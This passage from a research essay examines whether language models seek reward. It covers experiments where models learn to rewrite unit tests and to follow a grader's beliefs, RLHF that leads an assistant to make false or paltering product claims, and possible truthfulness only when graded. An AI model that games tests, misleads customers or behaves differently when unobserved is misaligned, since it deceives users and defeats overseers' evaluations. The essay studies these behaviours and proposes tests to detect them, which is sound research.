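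A separate check used models from outside the team. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on coding tasks with automatic grading until they learned to rewrite the unit tests. For list comprehensions, averaged over the three opposing parties, this training had a large effect on one model and a small one on the other:

| Model | Gap in the unmodified model | Gap after training that taught gaming |
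|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, and a grader's liking for list comprehensions shouldn't affect a model that rewrites tests by rote. The result therefore suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something general about pleasing graders. The evidence for Kimi K2.5 is weaker. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned gaming more thoroughly, but documents about OpenAI's graders and leadership may also have less effect on a model that OpenAI didn't make.

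### Other explanations for the rise

Later versions of o3 may simply remember the documents more often, since they mention them more. In the ten tasks with moral conflicts, among the answers with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the earliest version's referred to the documents, compared with 11% of the latest version's. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still rose, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each party, but this filter discarded nearly all of the early version's answers on those ten tasks.

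The filter also passed answers in which the model recalled the grader's preference but forgot the other party's. On the four original tests, the models almost never mentioned what users or leadership wanted or what the law required, though every version could usually state both parties' preferences when asked directly. In many cases, a late version may therefore have followed the grader because it considered nobody else. These cases still fit the definition of reward-seeking, since beliefs about the grader changed the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model weighed its developers' wishes and overruled them.

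Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, which also appeared among answers of similar length. The choice of log-odds doesn't explain it either, because plain percentages gave the same trend. Reduced realism is also an unlikely explanation, because later versions judged the documents only slightly less realistic, and to about the same degree for every party. It remains possible that programming and grading are closely related, so a model that reasons more like a programmer might also reason more about graders. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as close to programming, but they haven't yet done so.

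The method also depends on the model believing the documents. A search of about 80,000 answers found one in which a model wondered whether the information about its grader might be a trick, but such a search can find only the doubts that a model writes down. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was trained on about 56,000 documents presenting gaming as compatible with good behaviour, and then learned to game altered coding tests. The documents did not prevent it from becoming misaligned more generally, which suggests that a model may absorb a claim without applying it everywhere it is relevant. The implanted beliefs clearly changed o3's behaviour, so this objection does little to undermine the large gaps. It matters more for a small gap in a new model, which could mean either that the model doesn't pursue reward or that it never came to believe the documents.

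### What this does not show about released models

The study tested versions of o3 that had no safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Safety training might remove the tendency, or it might only hide it in situations that resemble safety tests. All the evidence of a rise over training comes from one run of one family of models.

The gaps of 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 2 points for the unmodified Kimi K2.5 suggest that the tendency varies widely between released models. But those figures concern list comprehensions in short programs, and they would overstate or understate the tendency if the documents about one party were more convincing than those about another.

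None of the tests used ordinary factual questions. Breaking a promise and falsifying a report are dishonest acts that help to finish a task, and a model could do both while still answering factual questions correctly. Training on code makes grading unusually easy to notice, so Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They also did not test what happens when the model believes that nobody will grade it, since the documents changed what the grader would reward but not whether there was a grader.

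The gap can't separate Carlsmith's reward-on-the-episode seekers from his schemers either, since both would follow the grader here.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings weaken the claim that only o3 thinks about graders, but they don't show how often that awareness leads to a false answer.

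### Comparing what a model believes with what it asserts

The grader gap shows whether a model responds to its grader, but not whether it knows the truth when it says something false. Testing that requires a separate measure of belief. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to the truth, and measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs.

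For each statement, they record the probability $p$ that the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question. They also record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$). The Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind claims of "true" and "false", $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are "true". The quantity $r$ is the ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

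Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1. If it asserts the first five and denies the rest, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts the first five and also four of the others, $\mu_1$ is about 0.54, $\mu_0$ is 0.1, $\sigma_p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.9, so $r$ is about 0.33 and the index is 0.67. A model that systematically asserted the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because it isn't indifferent to the truth and has to keep track of it to avoid it. The sign of $r$ is therefore needed to tell a systematic liar from a model that asserts what it believes.

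The main experiment used a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with some feature, such as 8K resolution, and asks an assistant about the cheapest item. The assistant's private information says that the item has the feature, says that it lacks the feature, or leaves the matter open. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. For Llama 3 8B, the share of replies claiming that the item had the feature changed as follows:

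| What the assistant's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The separate measure of belief did not worsen in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. When the assistant claimed that an item had a feature, it was bluffing if the information was missing and contradicting the information it had if the item lacked the feature.

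This favours the scoring account, since training for satisfaction produced the claims that satisfy customers. It also counts against any broad assumption that truthful habits survive, because the model reported correctly in 61.9% of the negative cases before training but only 25.8% afterwards. But unverified claims rose much less outside the shop, by 9.4% on a wider set of scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, compared with 55.6% in the shopping conversations. The trained models came from the same earlier project as the shopping data, so the bad signal may have done most of its harm close to where it applied, as the narrower version of the habits account predicts.

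The experiment can't show whether the model learned to please its grader or just to say yes, because training pushed only toward optimism and the two would look the same on this test. Fine-tuning two copies of the model on documents that make different claims about what raters like would help. If one copy came to believe that raters reward warnings about missing features and began to give them, its optimism was not a fixed habit.

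How researchers measure belief also matters. The probability of the first token in a multiple-choice answer is easy to record, but RLHF might change how a model handles such questions without changing what it represents. Ren and colleagues' repeated neutral questions have a similar weakness. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided it by reading internal activations, and they too found accurate beliefs in models that gave false answers. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses makes it more likely that models in these experiments kept accurate beliefs and withheld them. But none of the three methods can show whether the models did so out of habit or in pursuit of reward.

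A comparison of belief and assertion can also miss deception. Liang and colleagues measured paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its high risk. Each statement matches the model's belief, so the index stays low. Paltering became more frequent in the shop after RLHF, and they estimated by regression that each instance lowered the value of the customer's choice by 0.89 units, compared with 0.49 before. A model under pressure to satisfy raters and avoid false statements could palter more and still look honest by most existing measures.

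### When only correct answers earn reward

All the gaming described so far depended on a signal that rewarded something wrong. A perfect grader would remove that incentive, but it might not prevent a model from learning to reason about graders. Reward strengthens the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer, and reasoning about the tests can help a model write correct code. For example, it may predict that the tests will include an empty list, and handle that case properly.

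Suppose a model reasons about the tests in 10% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 50% of the others. A developer keeps only the correct programs and trains the model to produce more like them. Each round multiplies the odds that the model reasons about the tests by 60/50, or 1.2. If the success rates stay the same, after ten rounds the model reasons about the tests in about 41% of attempts, even though the developer has never rewarded a false or incomplete solution. When the model is then given a task whose tests are wrong, it is more likely to reason about how to pass them, so gaming could increase.

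*Verifier Errors in RLVR* allows for something similar in its mathematical account of gaming, where "correctness-to-hack leakage" is one of two forces that make hacks grow. The history of o3 is also loosely consistent with it, because reasoning about graders increased during training while, according to OpenAI, successful gaming stayed very low. But a few rewarded hacks could have had a large influence, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how reliable all the graders were.

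A direct test would start with solutions that thorough hidden tests have confirmed as correct. One copy of a model would train on those whose reasoning discusses the visible tests, and another on those whose reasoning discusses only the task. Both would then attempt problems with contradictory tests, like those in ImpossibleBench. If the first copy gamed the tests more often, correcting the signal would not be enough to prevent reward-seeking, and developers would also have to watch which reasoning they reinforce. If both copies gamed the tests equally often, and no more than before this training, that would support the more hopeful view that accurate grading mostly produces honest work.

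### The experiment that would count most

No study has yet combined the two kinds of evidence. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader but tested promises, reports and coding style. Liang and colleagues compared belief with assertion but did not vary the grader's preferences. The most informative experiment would change a model's beliefs about the grader and compare what it believes with what it asserts on factual questions, using the same model before and after safety training.

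An experiment could use ordinary misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on documents describing graders who reward agreement with the user and users who want to be corrected. They would fine-tune another copy on documents describing graders who reward correcting the user and users who want agreement. The documents should never mention arthritis or any other test topic, because the model might then learn the misconception itself. Each copy would then answer a user who states one of the misconceptions. Researchers would measure the copy's belief separately, through neutral questions and through a classifier fitted to the model's activations before fine-tuning.

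If both copies corrected the user, the model's truthful habits would have survived a direct incentive to abandon them. If both agreed with him while still representing the right answer, the model would have a fixed habit of sycophancy, and better grading could gradually weaken it. If the copies gave opposite answers in line with their graders, and their measured beliefs stayed the same, the model would be telling the truth only when it expected to be rewarded for it. If a copy's measured beliefs changed, the documents would have altered more than they should, and that copy's answers would be hard to interpret.

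Another pair of copies could learn that some conversations are never graded. This is difficult to arrange, since a model may suspect it is being tested no matter what it has read, but it comes closest to the situation that matters to users. Suppose the released version of a model answered questions about misconceptions the way it thought its grader preferred, and became unreliable when it believed nobody was grading. Its high scores on truthfulness tests would then be poor evidence of what it tells people when no grader will check its answers.
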